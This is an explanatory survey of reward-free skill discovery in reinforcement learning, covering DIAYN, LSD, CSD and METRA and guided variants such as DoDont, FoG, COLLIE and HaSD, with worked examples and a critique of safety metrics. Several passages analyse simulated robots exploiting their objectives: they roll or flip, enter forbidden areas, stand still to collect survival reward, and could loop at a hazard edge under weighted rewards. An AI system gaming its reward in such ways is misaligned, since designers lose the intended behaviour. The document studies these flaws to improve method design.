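# Guided skill discovery: steering reward-free exploration in reinforcement learning with human intent

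## How an agent learns skills without a reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes a state s, which for a simulated robot may be a list of coordinates and joint angles or a camera image. It then takes an action a and moves to the next state s′. Its policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Ordinarily the agent also receives a number, called the reward, at every step, and training adjusts the policy to increase the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode.

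Reinforcement learning usually requires someone to write and tune a reward function for each new behaviour. Unsupervised skill discovery is an attempt to learn behaviours without one. The agent spends a long first phase in its environment with no task and learns a set of distinct behaviours, which it can draw on when it is given tasks later. Some of these behaviours tend to be useless or unsafe, such as a robot rolling onto its back. Guided skill discovery adds a signal of human intent to steer the first phase. Several recent methods do this by modifying the same reward-free objective, which researchers developed in steps between 2018 and 2023.

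### Skills in a world without reward

The formal setting is a Markov decision process without a reward. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and a transition rule p(s′|s,a), which gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

The policy takes a second input, a code z. At the start of each episode, the training program draws z from a fixed distribution p(z), and the agent acts by π(a|s,z) with the same z until the episode ends. A skill is the behaviour the policy produces with a given code. All skills share a single neural network and differ only in their code. Codes can be discrete, such as the numbers 1 to 16, or continuous, such as points from a two-dimensional normal distribution.

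The simplest way to use skills on a later (downstream) task is to run each one, keep whichever earns the most reward and perhaps train it further. A hierarchical approach freezes the skill policy and uses the task reward to train a new controller, which chooses a code to give the policy at fixed intervals. In one set-up for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that appears in most of this literature, episodes last 200 steps and the controller picks a code every 25, so it makes eight decisions per episode instead of 200. Zero-shot selection needs no further training because a formula turns a goal state into a code. This only works if directions among the codes correspond to directions in the world, and the objective that first made skill discovery popular does little to ensure that.

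### Telling skills apart

That objective is mutual information. I(S;Z) measures how much a look at the state reduces one's uncertainty about the code:

I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S)

Here H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the code before observing the state, and H(Z|S) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Since p(z) is fixed, H(Z) is constant, so the agent can raise the mutual information only by visiting states that make the code easier to infer.

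The best-known method of this kind is DIAYN, which Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced. It trains a second network next to the policy, the discriminator q(z|s), which takes a state and outputs a probability for each code. The discriminator stands in for the true probability p(z|s), which nobody can compute exactly, and using it gives a lower bound on the mutual information. The policy's reward at each step is

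r = log q(z|s) − log p(z)

With four equally likely skills, p(z) is 1/4. If the discriminator does no better than chance, the reward is zero. If it assigns probability 1 to the right code, the reward reaches its maximum of log 4, about 1.39. Training alternates between improving the discriminator's ability to recover the code from the states and improving the policy's ability to reach states from which the code is easy to recover. The process is fairly stable because the two networks cooperate, rather than compete as they do in adversarial training.

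DIAYN's full objective also includes a bonus for random actions. Eysenbach and colleagues added it because two skills can be distinguishable while differing only slightly. They reasoned that a skill that acts as randomly as possible stays recognisable only if it keeps well away from the states of other skills. For small grid worlds, they derived the best solution mathematically, and in it the skills divide the grid evenly. On simulated robots, DIAYN produced running, hopping, flipping and gliding without a task reward.

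DIAYN did worse in later tests. In *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) trained DIAYN with continuous codes on Ant, and the robot learned to strike poses on the spot. They also found that the state changed less between the start and end of an episode after DIAYN training than under a policy that acts at random, both on Ant and on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane.

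Rescaling the states, or transforming them in any other reversible way, does not change the mutual information. Suppose one skill ends a centimetre to the left of the start and another ends a centimetre to the right. If the discriminator can tell these positions apart, the mutual information is log 2, and it is still log 2 if the endpoints are a kilometre apart. Bending a knee to one of two angles therefore scores as well as walking in one of two directions. It is also much easier to learn, and its outcome is more predictable, which helps the discriminator. So the posing robots don't really contradict the running ones in the original paper, because the objective scores both equally and training drifts to whichever is easier to learn.

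The DIAYN paper already included a workaround, in which the discriminator receives only part of the state, such as the robot's centre of mass. Skills then have to differ in location. But a person has to choose which part to use, and the agent no longer learns behaviours that don't show up in it, such as turning on the spot.

### Paying for distance

Distance-maximizing skill discovery uses an objective that favors large changes. The first such method was LSD, which Park, Choi and colleagues proposed in the same 2022 paper. Their derivation shows where mutual information fails as an objective.

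They started from an older variant that looks only at the first state s₀ and the last state s_T of an episode. Let φ be a learned function that maps each state to a point in a latent space with as many dimensions as the code, and let the displacement φ(s_T) − φ(s₀) serve as the guess for z. With a Gaussian discriminator, the quantity to maximize is, up to a constant, minus half the squared error of that guess. Multiplying out the square gives two terms that matter:

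(φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))ᵀz − ½‖φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)‖²

The first term is an inner product, which grows as the displacement aligns with z and as it gets longer. The second term penalizes length. Together they are highest when the displacement equals z, even if the robot has barely moved. LSD drops the second term, so longer displacements in the direction of z always score higher.

That alone would be too easy to satisfy, since φ could multiply all its outputs by a thousand and the score would rise a thousandfold without the robot stirring any further. So φ needs a limit on how far apart it may place two states. The general form of the objective, which Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, wrote down for an arbitrary distance function d, is:

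maximize over π and φ: E[ Σₜ (φ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ))ᵀz ]

subject to ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ d(x,y) for all states x and y

The agent's reward for a step from s to s′ is (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz. Because d caps the latent distance between any two states, the agent can earn a large return only by moving far, as measured by d, in the direction set by its code z.

The codes also have to average to zero. If their mean had a positive first coordinate c, the agent could run to the same faraway state regardless of its code and earn c times the distance on average, so all skills would collapse into one. For discrete skills, LSD therefore uses zero-mean vectors with a 1 in the skill's own place and −1/(N−1) in every other place, where N is the number of skills.

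How does one enforce the constraint on a neural network? LSD could use a shortcut, spectral normalization, which rescales the network's weights so that φ cannot stretch ordinary straight-line distances. For other choices of d no such shortcut exists, and the later methods use a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight λ ≥ 0 that training adjusts along with everything else. Each round goes like this:

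1. Draw codes, run the policy, and store the transitions (s, z, s′).
2. Update φ to increase the average of (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz + λ·min(ε, d(s,s′) − ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖).
3. Update λ to decrease the average of λ·min(ε, d(s,s′) − ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖).
4. Update the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz.

The difference d(s,s′) − ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ is how far the distance between φ(s) and φ(s′) falls below the cap. When that distance exceeds the cap, the difference is negative and step 3 raises λ, so the violation is penalized more heavily in the next round. When the difference is positive, λ shrinks. The small constant ε limits how much φ can gain by staying under the cap, because otherwise φ might do well by shrinking all distances.

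### A point on a plane

Suppose an agent is a point on an infinite plane. Its state is its position (x, y), and at each step it can stay still or move one unit in any direction. Let d = 1 for every pair of neighbouring states. The map φ(s) = s satisfies the constraint because a unit step changes φ by exactly one. Let the code be z = (0, 1), which points north, and let the episode last T steps.

If the agent walks north, its position changes by (0, 1) at each step. The inner product of this change with z is 1, so the return is T. If it walks east, its position changes by (1, 0), so the inner product and the return are both 0. Standing still also gives a return of 0. Walking south gives −T, and walking north-east gives about 0.71·T.

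The route itself makes no difference. Written out, the sum of the rewards is

(s₁ − s₀)ᵀz + (s₂ − s₁)ᵀz + … + (s_T − s_{T−1})ᵀz = (s_T − s₀)ᵀz

Every intermediate position is added once and subtracted once, so the sum is the net displacement along z. An agent that walks north for half the episode and back for the other half therefore gets a total reward of zero. If the constant were some other number c, the map could scale to φ(s) = c·s, which would multiply every return by c and leave their ranking unchanged. The cancellation is exact for a plain sum, but only approximate when later rewards are discounted, as they usually are in implementations, by a factor of about 0.99 per step. The same cancellation works for any φ, but the sum is then displacement in latent space, which matches displacement on the ground only to the extent that φ preserves it.

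If DIAYN has four skills on the same plane, each of which takes one step in a different compass direction and then stops, a good discriminator can identify each skill's code with certainty after that step. Each skill then earns 1.39 per step for the rest of the episode. Skills that keep walking for all T steps earn no more than that, apart from any randomness bonus. Under the distance reward, a skill that stops after one step earns 1 in total, while one that keeps walking earns T.

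The example also shows how zero-shot selection works. To get from s to a goal g, the agent takes the latent vector φ(g) − φ(s), scales it to the usual length of a code, and runs the skill with that code, repeating the calculation along the way. In the LSD paper, Park and colleagues tested this in nearly the same toy world. They trained on ten-step episodes, then gave the agent a hundred steps to reach a random goal. LSD reached every goal when goals were up to 40 units out along each axis, and 92 per cent when the range grew to 80. Plain DIAYN reached 41 per cent within a range of 10. A DIAYN variant whose policy cannot see its own position reached every goal within a range of 10, but only 35 per cent at 40 and 15 per cent at 80. They guess, plausibly, that DIAYN does worse because it ties codes to places, so a distant goal needs a code that rarely came up in training, whereas LSD ties codes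 to directions, which work equally well at any distance.

### Which distance?

Given the objective, the choice of d determines what the agent learns. LSD, CSD and METRA, all with Seohong Park as first author, differ mainly in the d they use.

LSD uses the Euclidean distance ‖x − y‖ between the two state vectors. On Ant and a simulated humanoid, this produced skills that travel far in almost every direction, farther than those of earlier methods that used hand-picked coordinates. But Euclidean distance treats every coordinate alike, so a robot arm at a table can change its state a great deal by waving its gripper and has no particular incentive to touch the object in front of it. LSD's experiments with a robot arm avoided this problem by having the method consider only the object. The problem is worse with camera images, because pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor measure of how far apart two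 scenes are.

CSD, the method of the 2023 controllability paper, makes d large for transitions that are rare under the current skills. A density model q(s′|s), a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and covariance Σ(s), learns which next states the present skills usually produce, and the distance is

d(s,s′) = (s′ − μ(s))ᵀ Σ(s)⁻¹ (s′ − μ(s))

which is, up to scale and terms that Park and colleagues treat as constant, the negative log-probability of the transition. As a skill becomes routine, its transitions become likely, d falls, and so does the reward for them. In a simulated kitchen this produced a kind of curriculum. Early on the distance was large for moving the sliding cabinet door; once the agent could do that, the distance shrank and the agent went on to lifting the kettle and opening the microwave. With 16 discrete skills CSD hit on average 10 of the 13 kitchen tasks, against 4 for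 DIAYN and 2 for LSD. The count is a generous one, since a task scored if a single one of 50 sampled runs achieved it, but it was equally generous to all. The authors also trained LSD with a Lagrange multiplier and left its Euclidean distance in place. That version did not learn to move objects on the robot-arm tasks, so the credit belongs to the new d.

A learned d like this one is not a proper distance, because it need not be symmetric and a detour through a third state may be shorter than the direct route. The CSD paper proves that this does no harm. Distances in the latent space obey the triangle inequality, so if d allows 10 between x and y but only 3 in total by way of w, φ can place x and y at most 3 apart. The constraint therefore acts as if d were a proper distance, set by the shortest route between each pair of states. This means any non-negative function can serve as d, a result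 that turned out to matter more for guided skill discovery than CSD itself.

METRA, from Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, measures time: d(x,y) is the smallest number of steps in which the agent could get from x to y. It depends on how the world works and not on how the state is written down, so it makes sense for images as well. Nobody can compute it for every pair of states in a large environment, but nobody has to. It is enough to require

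‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ ≤ 1

for states one step apart. If y lies k steps from x, the path between them consists of k such steps, each moves φ by at most 1, and by the triangle inequality the whole path moves it by at most k. The constraint in the toy example was this one.

A two-dimensional latent space cannot represent everything about a robot with dozens of joints, and temporal distance determines what it keeps. A leg swings from one extreme to the other in a few steps, while crossing the floor takes hundreds. Since φ increases the objective most by encoding whatever takes longest to traverse, it tends to keep position and discard posture. Park and colleagues compare this to principal component analysis, the standard technique for finding the few directions along which data vary most. They also showed that the objective approximates a variant of mutual information based on the Wasserstein distance,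 which measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Unlike mutual information, this variant depends on how far the probability has to move. LSD and CSD maximize the same quantity with other metrics.

The experiments compared METRA with 11 earlier methods on five simulated robot environments, three of which provided only 64-by-64-pixel camera images as input. METRA was the only method that learned to move around in the image-based quadruped and humanoid environments. The floors in those two environments had a colour gradient to help the robot work out where it was, and the other methods had this aid too. METRA's skills also performed best or close to best on five downstream tasks, in which a higher-level controller used them.

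The paper lists some limitations. Latent distance is the same in both directions, but falling off a ledge takes less time than climbing back, so φ has to keep the distance within the shorter of the two times and may place such states too close together. The reward favours straight lines in latent space, which might narrow the range of skills. The experiments covered only walking robots and robot arms, not environments like video games.

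### What later work kept

DIAYN, LSD and CSD are now mostly of historical interest or used as baselines, and the guided methods since then build on METRA. *Do's and Don'ts* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes its method as one line of code added to METRA, and relies on the CSD theorem to replace d with a trained classifier. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2025) rescales METRA's reward and compares the result with LSD and unmodified METRA, among other methods. *COLLIE* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the bound of 1 per step and the reward (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz, and multiplies that reward by a number that depends on the state.

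## What agents learn when nobody guides them, and how it is measured

METRA's distance reward is the same for a pit as for any other spot that takes equally long to reach. Posture hardly affects the reward, so a robot that rolls north earns about as much as one that runs north at the same speed. In simulation, unguided agents do roll, and they wander into areas that people have marked as off limits.

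Yang and colleagues measured how often METRA's skills turn a simulated cheetah upside down. On HalfCheetah, where the policy receives the robot's state as a list of numbers, METRA flipped the cheetah 50 per cent of the time. On a similar cheetah whose policy sees only camera images, it did so in over 70 per cent of episodes. Both figures come from only three training runs. In the camera version, Yang and colleagues' guided method covered about as much ground with far fewer flips, so flipping didn't help METRA travel farther. Kim and colleagues found that METRA mainly learned to roll on a simulated quadruped, and that it covered less ground than an agent guided by videos of running. Presumably rolling is easier to discover than a gait that coordinates four legs.

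Researchers used to count flipping as a success. Eysenbach and colleagues listed it among DIAYN's skills, and Park and colleagues mention backflips in the METRA paper as a sign that discrete codes produce even more diverse skills. Later researchers object to flipping because it could damage a real robot. This judgement depends on what people want from robots, which the skill discovery objective has no term for.

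When a task forbids some areas, one can calculate how much of an agent's coverage would fall in the permitted area if it ignored the restriction. In Ant North, Luan and colleagues permit the robot only where y ≥ |x|, a wedge that opens northwards from the starting point. The wedge covers a quarter of the plane, so an agent that spread out evenly would have about 25 per cent of its visited map cells inside it. METRA's share was 20.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 14.7 points across five runs. In HalfCheetah Right, where the permitted area is half of a line, its share was 48.0 per cent. METRA receives no information about which areas are forbidden, and it does not particularly favour them.

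### Danger, irrelevance and waste

Arguments for guidance often conflate the complaints that unguided skills are dangerous, that they are irrelevant to later tasks, and that learning them wastes training. Danger and usefulness are separate, since rolling to a goal can be dangerous but still useful, and holding a pose can be harmless without helping with any later task.

Some skills, such as falling, can damage a real robot. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) therefore includes a safety constraint in *URSA*, the method it introduces for discovering skills on real robots. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) reports that many discovery methods produce overly aggressive or unsafe behaviour, though most of the research remains in simulation. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois et al. (2026) make the same criticism of distance-maximizing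 methods in particular, which they say ignore the context of the environment.

The simulated cheetah can't be damaged, so the flipping rates are evidence of risky behaviour but not of damage. In Ant North, the forbidden ground is physically identical to the permitted ground. A real pit would stop the robot, and a stopped robot gets no further reward from METRA. Tests with hazards that exist only on a map may therefore overestimate how often an unguided agent would end up in real ones.

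The humanoid robot shows how learned skills can be irrelevant. Yang and colleagues report that no existing unsupervised method could get the camera-based humanoid to stand up, although METRA does move it around the floor. In a variant they built, where an anchor above the robot's head holds it upright, METRA learned to wriggle in every direction in a squat. These skills are diverse by METRA's standard, but they are a poor starting point for someone who wants the robot to walk.

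Unguided exploration can waste training because the state space is so large. Park and colleagues point out that an agent rewarded only for novelty can keep finding new combinations of joint angles forever without getting far across the floor. METRA's small latent space avoids much of this, but the reward still treats every direction in it alike. Kim and colleagues add that a robot with many joints may learn to stand fairly easily but take an exceedingly long time to discover running. In Luan and colleagues' experiments, one training run on Ant consists of 10,000 rounds of eight 200-step episodes, or 16 million steps. If only the northern wedge matters, about four fifths of the ground METRA covers by the end is of no use. The wasted share of training time may be different, but this suggests it is large.

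### Counting cells

To put a number on safe exploration, Kim and colleagues introduced safe state coverage. They divide the floor into cells one unit wide, sample 48 codes, and run each skill with the policy's randomness switched off. A cell counts as visited if any of the runs enters it. If S is the number of safe cells visited and U the number of unsafe ones, then

safe state coverage = S − U

Luan and colleagues also report the safe state ratio, which is the share quoted above for Ant North:

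safe state ratio = S / (S + U)

Their averages for the two best-known unguided methods show how much these measures can differ. In Ant Range, the permitted area is a circle of radius 20 around a point just north of the start. In Ant Hole, the ant may go anywhere except four circular holes of radius 12. Not-Flip restricts the agent's posture rather than its location.

| Task | METRA coverage | METRA ratio | DIAYN coverage | DIAYN ratio |
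|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant North | −1,425.8 | 20.4% | −4.2 | 0% |
| Ant Range | −1,247.4 | 23.9% | 4.2 | 0% |
| Ant Hole | 1,179.0 | 74.7% | 4.2 | 100% |
| HalfCheetah Not-Flip | 187.2 | 89.2% | 8.8 | 75.2% |

Neither method receives information about what is forbidden, so both behave in much the same way across the three Ant tasks. Solving the two formulas for S and U supports this, since the averages imply that METRA visited roughly 2,400 cells in each task. Its coverage ranges from −1,426 to 1,179 because the experimenters put the hazards in different places.

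DIAYN barely moves. Its Ant visits about four cells around the starting point, which is the tip of the wedge in Ant North and safe ground in Ant Hole. The same four cells therefore earn a ratio of 0 per cent on one map and 100 per cent on the other. (One of DIAYN's figures for Ant Range must be wrong, since coverage can't be positive if no visited cell is safe. The start is well inside the circle, so the ratio is the likelier mistake.)

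A perfect ratio may therefore mean only that the robot stayed near its starting point. Coverage penalizes this, but it can be high for an agent that often enters hazards. Suppose one agent visits 100 safe cells and no unsafe ones, while another visits 1,000 safe cells and 300 unsafe ones. The first has a coverage of 100 and a ratio of 100 per cent. The second has a coverage of 700 and a ratio of 77 per cent, so it ranks higher on coverage but lower on ratio.

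The disagreement is about how heavily to penalize an unsafe cell. Coverage sets the penalty at one safe cell. If the penalty is k safe cells, the adventurous agent scores 1,000 − 300k and falls behind the cautious one once k exceeds 3. A penalty of 3 might be too high when the unsafe cell is part of a flower bed, but it is far too low when the cell is part of a stairwell.

This is close to what happened in Ant Hole. METRA visited about 1,780 safe cells and 600 unsafe ones, and still had the highest coverage of any method except the oracle, a version of Luan and colleagues' method with a hand-written guidance signal. Its lead over the best guided methods was smaller than the variation between runs. If each unsafe cell cancelled out three safe ones, METRA would score below DIAYN, whose robot didn't move.

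Neither measure accounts for how often the agent enters a hazard, or how badly. A cell counts once whether a single run clips its corner or all 48 runs end there, and the edge of a hole counts the same as the bottom. Both measures also cover only the skills at the time of evaluation, so they leave out every fall and collision during the millions of training steps, which are the ones that would wreck a physical robot.

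Counting cells is particularly awkward when the hazard is a posture. METRA's ratio on Not-Flip is 89.2 per cent, yet Yang and colleagues found that it flips the same type of robot half the time. The two groups used different implementations, so some of the gap may reflect a real difference in behaviour. But a cheetah can also flip during an episode and still cross most of its cells the right way up, and it is unclear from the written definition how to score a cell that the robot has crossed both ways. The share of time or of episodes is a more informative measure of flipping.

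### Trying the skills on a task

Downstream performance is the reward that the learned skills earn on a task given after discovery. This measure is closer to what a user cares about, but it depends heavily on what the task rewards. Kim and colleagues train a controller that picks a new code every 50 steps and receives a reward of 10 for getting within 3 units of a goal. Yang and colleagues use a similar test. Neither describes a penalty for how the agent moves, so a cheetah that rolls to the goal can earn the full reward.

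Luan and colleagues do penalize hazards. At each step in their Ant tasks, the robot earns 1 point for surviving, plus its forward or sideways speed, whichever is greater, and loses 20 points if it is in the forbidden area. Unlike a count of cells, this score penalizes a long stay in a hazard more than a short one. However, they used the same forbidden area when training the guided methods, so the test mostly checks whether those methods learned their guidance. It provides little evidence of how they would perform on tasks that nobody had in mind during training.

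The survival reward also lets an agent score well by standing still. An Ant that stands still on safe ground for a 200-step episode collects 200 points. DIAYN had the highest average of any method on Ant Range, at 210. The oracle averaged −596 and METRA −1,149, because their robots travelled and often left the circle.

Averages over randomly chosen skills also understate what an agent with a wide repertoire can do, since a user would normally pick a good skill. On Ant Hole, METRA's skills averaged 224 points, but its best skill earned 1,193, slightly more than the oracle's best at 1,165. On Ant North, its skills averaged −1,897 and its best earned 1,249, compared with 1,522 for the oracle's best. METRA did worst on Ant Range, where its best skill earned 265 and the oracle's earned 718.

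These figures lend some support to leaving the agent unguided. Agents learn skills before there is a task because nobody knows what the task will be, so anyone who guides the agent is guessing which behaviours will matter. Park and colleagues therefore designed METRA to learn a broad range of potentially useful behaviour. With zero-shot skill selection, METRA did better on five goal-reaching tasks than LEXA, an earlier method built for reaching goals. An agent that has learned to go everywhere probably has a usable skill for a goal in the south, but one guided to stay in the north may not.

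How much harm bad skills do depends on where training takes place. In simulation, a user can try hundreds of skills, discard the ones that enter a hole, and lose little besides computing time. Even then, the later task's reward has to penalize the hazard, or the user may pick a skill that goes straight through it. On a physical robot, selecting skills after training is too late, because the robot may be destroyed before training ends.

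## How a guidance signal changes the learning objective

To keep a robot out of hazards during training, people have to change what training rewards. Luan and colleagues give a general objective that covers most of the ways to do this:

maximize over π and φ: J_discovery + η·J_guide

subject to C_discovery ≤ 0 and C_guide ≤ c

J_discovery is a reward-free objective such as METRA's, and C_discovery is that objective's own constraint. J_guide measures how well the behaviour matches what people want, and η is its weight. C_guide measures how far the behaviour breaks a rule, and c is the largest violation the designer tolerates.

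The most direct way to use this form is to add a reward. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, do so in a method called HaSD, where the agent receives at each step

r = η·r_H(s,a) + (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz

Here r_H is a reward model trained on human comparisons of behaviour. The two terms can conflict, since the distance reward favours walking straight through a hazard that r_H penalizes. η sets the rate at which the agent then trades one for the other.

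A constraint rules out some behaviours without changing the reward. In SASD, an earlier method for safety-aware skill discovery, the user writes down a safety rule and an extra network learns to predict violations of it. Some related methods start from a task and look for several ways of doing it. DOMiNO, for example, maximizes diversity while requiring every policy to do well on the task, and SMERL pays a diversity bonus only to skills whose return is close to the best known. Kim and colleagues tried SMERL with their own guidance signal as the task reward, and the robots learned to stand upright near the starting point. They attribute this to SMERL's mutual-information objective, which has the same weakness as DIAYN's, so the result is weak evidence about constraints or thresholds themselves.

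Guidance can also limit where the objective rewards diversity. CDP, an earlier method from Hussonnois's group, finds the regions people prefer and learns skills that reach goals inside them. Hussonnois and colleagues have since pointed out that a robot can reach a preferred region by a bad route. DDG trains a classifier on expert behaviour and encourages skills to differ only in the features the classifier has learned to use. This resembles showing DIAYN's discriminator only the robot's centre of mass, but DDG learns the features from data instead of having a person choose them.

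Three recent methods multiply the distance reward by a guidance signal w(s), so that the agent earns more for progress in desirable states than in undesirable ones. In DoDont (Kim et al.), w comes from a classifier trained on videos. In FoG (Yang et al.), it comes from a language or vision model, and in COLLIE (Luan et al.), from the distance to states that people have labelled.

### From a constraint to a weight

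The multiplication looks like a simple heuristic, but Kim and colleagues derived it from the distance constraint. Any non-negative function can serve as the distance d, so w can take the place of METRA's fixed bound of 1. The objective stays the same, and the constraint becomes

‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ w(s) for neighbouring states s and s′

Where w(s) is 2, φ can change by up to 2 in one step, so the maximum reward for that step is twice as large as in METRA. The reward is zero where w(s) is 0, because φ can't change there.

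The policy's reward in this version is still (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz, which doesn't contain w, so the agent gets no guidance until φ has been trained to satisfy the constraint. Kim and colleagues tested this version on the quadruped, with videos of running as desirable examples and videos of random movement as undesirable ones. The robot's running score fell at the start of training, and the robot took a long time to stand up again. With w in the reward, it learned the desired behaviour early. The delay would cause an additional problem in COLLIE, because w changes whenever people supply new labels and φ would have to adapt each time.

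To move w into the reward, define a rescaled map φ′ by φ(s) = w(s)φ′(s). (The prime on φ marks the new map, while s′ is still the next state.) Then

φ(s′) − φ(s) = w(s′)φ′(s′) − w(s)φ′(s)

= w(s)(φ′(s′) − φ′(s)) + (w(s′) − w(s))φ′(s′)

Suppose the last term is small enough to drop. Dividing the constraint by w(s) then gives ‖φ′(s′) − φ′(s)‖ ≤ 1, which is METRA's constraint again, and the reward becomes

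r = w(s)(φ′(s′) − φ′(s))ᵀz

Luan and colleagues justify dropping the term by assuming that w is continuous, so w(s) and w(s′) should be nearly equal when s and s′ are one step apart. But the term multiplies the difference in w by φ′(s′), whose length is the distance of s′ from the latent origin. Suppose φ′(s) = s and w falls from 1 to 0 at the edge of a hazard 20 units from the origin. The dropped term then has a length of about 20, while the length of the remaining term can't exceed 1. Even if w falls by only 0.05 per step, the dropped term still has a length of 1 at that distance.

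The size of the term also depends on where the latent origin is, even though adding a constant to φ doesn't change METRA's objective. Choosing the origin to make the term small at one boundary would make it large at boundaries farther away.

The other two derivations also have gaps. Kim and colleagues don't mention an approximation, and they divide φ(s) by a classifier output that depends on both s and s′, so their rescaled map isn't a function of the state alone. Yang and colleagues start from the weighted reward, work back to the constraint, and call the two forms equivalent. Their argument divides by the weight, which is impossible for the undesirable states in their main experiments because they give those states a weight of zero.

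The weighted reward is a different objective from the constrained version wherever w changes sharply, and the theory behind the constrained version doesn't justify it. The weighted reward may still work well.

The methods also differ on details that the derivation leaves open. COLLIE weights a step by the state where it begins. FoG uses the state where the step ends, because Yang and colleagues care about where the agent arrives, and DoDont's classifier uses both. In DoDont's published algorithm, the weight affects only the policy, and φ is trained exactly as in METRA. In COLLIE, the weight also enters the objective for φ, so training pushes the latent map more strongly to spread out the states that people like.

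### What a weight charges for a hazard

The earlier example of a point on a plane can show how an agent behaves around a hazard under such a reward. Suppose z points north, φ(s) = s, each step is one unit long, and w is 1 on safe ground and 0 in the hazard. The arithmetic that follows is an independent check on the published formulas, not a result from the papers.

In the constrained version, as in METRA, the rewards along a route add up to the net displacement, so two routes to the same end point earn the same return, even if one runs through a hazard. Once w multiplies each step's reward, the intermediate positions no longer cancel. The agent then earns less reward for progress inside the hazard, as the designer intends, but the change also has a side effect.

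Suppose the agent walks 10 units north on safe ground, steps sideways into a hazard, walks 10 units south and steps out again. The northward leg earns a reward of 10. The southward leg would earn −10 in METRA, but here it earns 0 because w is zero in the hazard. The sideways steps also earn 0 because they are at right angles to z. The agent therefore returns to its starting point with a total reward of 10 and can repeat the loop. On open ground, the loop is a poor strategy because it earns less than half the reward per step of walking straight on, which earns 1. It becomes attractive when the safe ground ends and the agent can make no more progress.

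At such an edge, the loop can be as short as two steps. With COLLIE's weighting, a step north out of the safe area earns 1 and the step back earns 0. With FoG's weighting, the same steps earn 0 and −1, so the agent gains nothing by taking them. FoG has the same problem when the safe area is north of the hazard, because a step into safety then earns 1 and the step back into danger earns 0.

It is unclear whether trained robots exploit this. The best place to look is Ant Range, because every direction eventually leads out of the permitted circle. Luan and colleagues report that 94.3 per cent of the cells visited by the oracle, which uses a hand-written signal, were safe. Yet the oracle averaged −596 on the later task, which deducts 20 points for each unsafe step. Even if the robots earned nothing for speed, that average implies that about 40 of the 200 steps were outside the circle. The robots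 apparently spent a lot of time in a small part of the forbidden area. Hovering at the edge would produce these figures, but so would running over the edge and stopping, as a robot in a zero-weight area gains nothing by coming back. The problem isn't universal, since the oracle averaged 1,111 points in Ant North, where the permitted wedge has no northern limit.

Under the same assumptions, we can work out when the agent will go round a hazard. In Ant Hole, the northern hole is a circle of radius 12 centred 20 units from the start, so it spans 8 to 32 units north of the start. An agent that walks straight through forgoes 24 units of reward, because it earns nothing for 24 steps.

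To avoid the hole, the agent walks diagonally for 16 units until it touches the rim, then follows the rim for another 7.7. It is now level with the centre of the hole and can walk due north. It has taken 23.7 steps to get 20 units north, so the detour has added about 3.7. That is much less than 24, so the agent goes round.

In another example, a wall-shaped hazard that the robot can walk through replaces the hole. It is 2 units deep and 40 wide, and its near side is 20 units north of the start. The robot loses 2 by crossing it. The shortest way round leads to a corner 20 units north and 20 units to the side, which is 28.3 units from the start instead of 20. The robot would lose 8.3 by taking this detour, so it crosses the hazard.

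Doubling the weight of safe ground doesn't help, because it doubles both losses. Making w negative in the hazard would violate the constraint the method started from, since a distance can't be negative. It would also reverse the reward there, so the agent would be rewarded for walking south through the hazard. A non-negative weight can at most remove the reward for progress made inside the hazard, which is very little if the hazard is thin, however much damage it does. Such a weight can therefore discourage the agent from entering a hazard but can't forbid it.

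In Ant Hole, the trained robots behave as the calculation predicts. With the oracle's signal, 98.9 per cent of the visited cells were safe, compared with 74.7 per cent for METRA. A correct signal helped far less in Safety-Gym, where a small car drives among randomly placed hazards. Only 37 per cent of the cells visited with the oracle's signal were safe, compared with 28 per cent for METRA. Crossing a hazard may have reduced the objective only slightly, but poor steering could also explain the result.

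### Multiplying or adding

An added penalty has no such ceiling, so the designer can make it as large as necessary, though the agent still weighs it against progress. If the agent keeps its reward for progress but loses p for every step in the hazard, crossing the wall incurs a total penalty of 2p, so any p above about 4.1 makes the detour worthwhile. For the round hole, a p of 0.16 is enough.

HaSD has this freedom, since its r_H can be negative. Hussonnois and colleagues train it on the choices of a simulated teacher. In a simple two-dimensional room, the teacher's rule subtracts 1 point per step in a hazard. In a harder version with simulated robots, it subtracts 100 points per step in a hazard and 10 for passing through a wall. The agent receives only a network's estimate of these numbers, inferred from comparisons, and in the main experiments HaSD multiplies that estimate by 0.2. So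 a penalty of 100 in the teacher's rule may be far from 100 during training.

In the direct comparisons so far, multiplying the skill reward by the guidance signal has worked better than adding the signal to it. Kim and colleagues compared the two on the camera-based cheetah, with the ground to the left of the start marked as hazardous. None of the several coefficients they tried for the added term matched the multiplied version, though they concede that careful tuning might close the gap. When Luan and colleagues replaced COLLIE's reward with the additive form (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz + w(s), safe state coverage fell from 1,333 to 1,161 on Ant North. On Ant Hole it fell from 1,149 to 354, far below unguided METRA's 1,179.

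A likely explanation for the last result is that the added term rewards the robot for being in a good place whether or not it moves. Early in training, when the robot can barely walk, that bonus is probably most of the reward it receives, and the reward for travelling is small by comparison. Under multiplication, a robot that stands still receives no reward anywhere. It is less likely that the result arises because w(s) is never negative and so can't punish. When all episodes have the same length, a bonus of 1 for every safe step ranks skills in exactly the same order as a penalty of 1 for every unsafe step, because only the gap between safe and unsafe matters.

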